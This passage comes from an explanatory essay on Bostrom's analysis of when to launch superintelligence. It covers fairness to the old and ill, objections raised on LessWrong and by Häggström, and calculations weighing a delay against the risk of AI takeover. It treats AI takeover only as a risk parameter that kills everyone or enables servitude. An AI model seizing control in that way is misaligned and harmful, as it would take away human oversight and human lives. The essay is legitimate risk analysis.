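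### Whose interests count

People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a bad launch and may not live to see a later one. Bostrom argues that giving their interests extra weight, as many theories of fairness do, makes the best launch date earlier.

Someone might object that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, so the young should come first. This view would make the best date significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

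In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, including happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting stance correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

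Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, which might have ended humanity long ago. That is a good objection to letting one generation's interests decide the matter. A defender of the model replied that most people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, and pointed to falling birth rates. But people can have few children and still care a great deal about whether anyone comes after them.

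A further objection is that failure could be worse than death. For example, powerful people might use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose one in ten failed launches led to 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, and the rest killed everyone. The limit in the go/no-go model would fall from 97 to 88 percent. If every failure were that bad, it would fall to 49 percent.

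Critics also pointed out that AI isn't the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that better anti-ageing medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would be a reason to launch later. One commenter thought he should have estimated how likely such advances are over the next few decades instead of treating them as a side case. If ordinary medicine could keep most people alive for another 50 years, they would lose little by waiting for a very safe system.

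The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain than most people from rapid medical progress. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could push development into military programmes or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months.

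### The small role of purity

Neither Barnett's calculation nor Bostrom's includes *r*, because a happy AI civilisation would not benefit the people a takeover had killed. Someone who expects the AI systems to build a wonderful civilisation should therefore accept the same delay as someone who expects them to build nothing.

Whether the risk is pure can still matter in two ways. An AI that stays in control might keep some people alive, whereas an asteroid that ends all complex life would not, and the formula accounts for this through *k*. Existing people may also care about what follows them, as Kulveit argued. A takeover would then be worse to the extent that it frustrated their wishes, and some people would mind a good AI civilisation less than an empty planet.

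For the two-year slowdown that Amodei proposed, the size of the risk matters much more. Suppose AI would otherwise save everyone who dies during those two years, and a takeover would kill everybody. If the risk is 25 percent, the slowdown has to cut it by 1.2 percentage points, or about a twentieth, to save as many lives as it loses. If the risk is 2 percent, it has to cut it by 1.6 points, or four-fifths. Safety researchers might well manage the first cut in two years, but the second would require extraordinarily fast progress.
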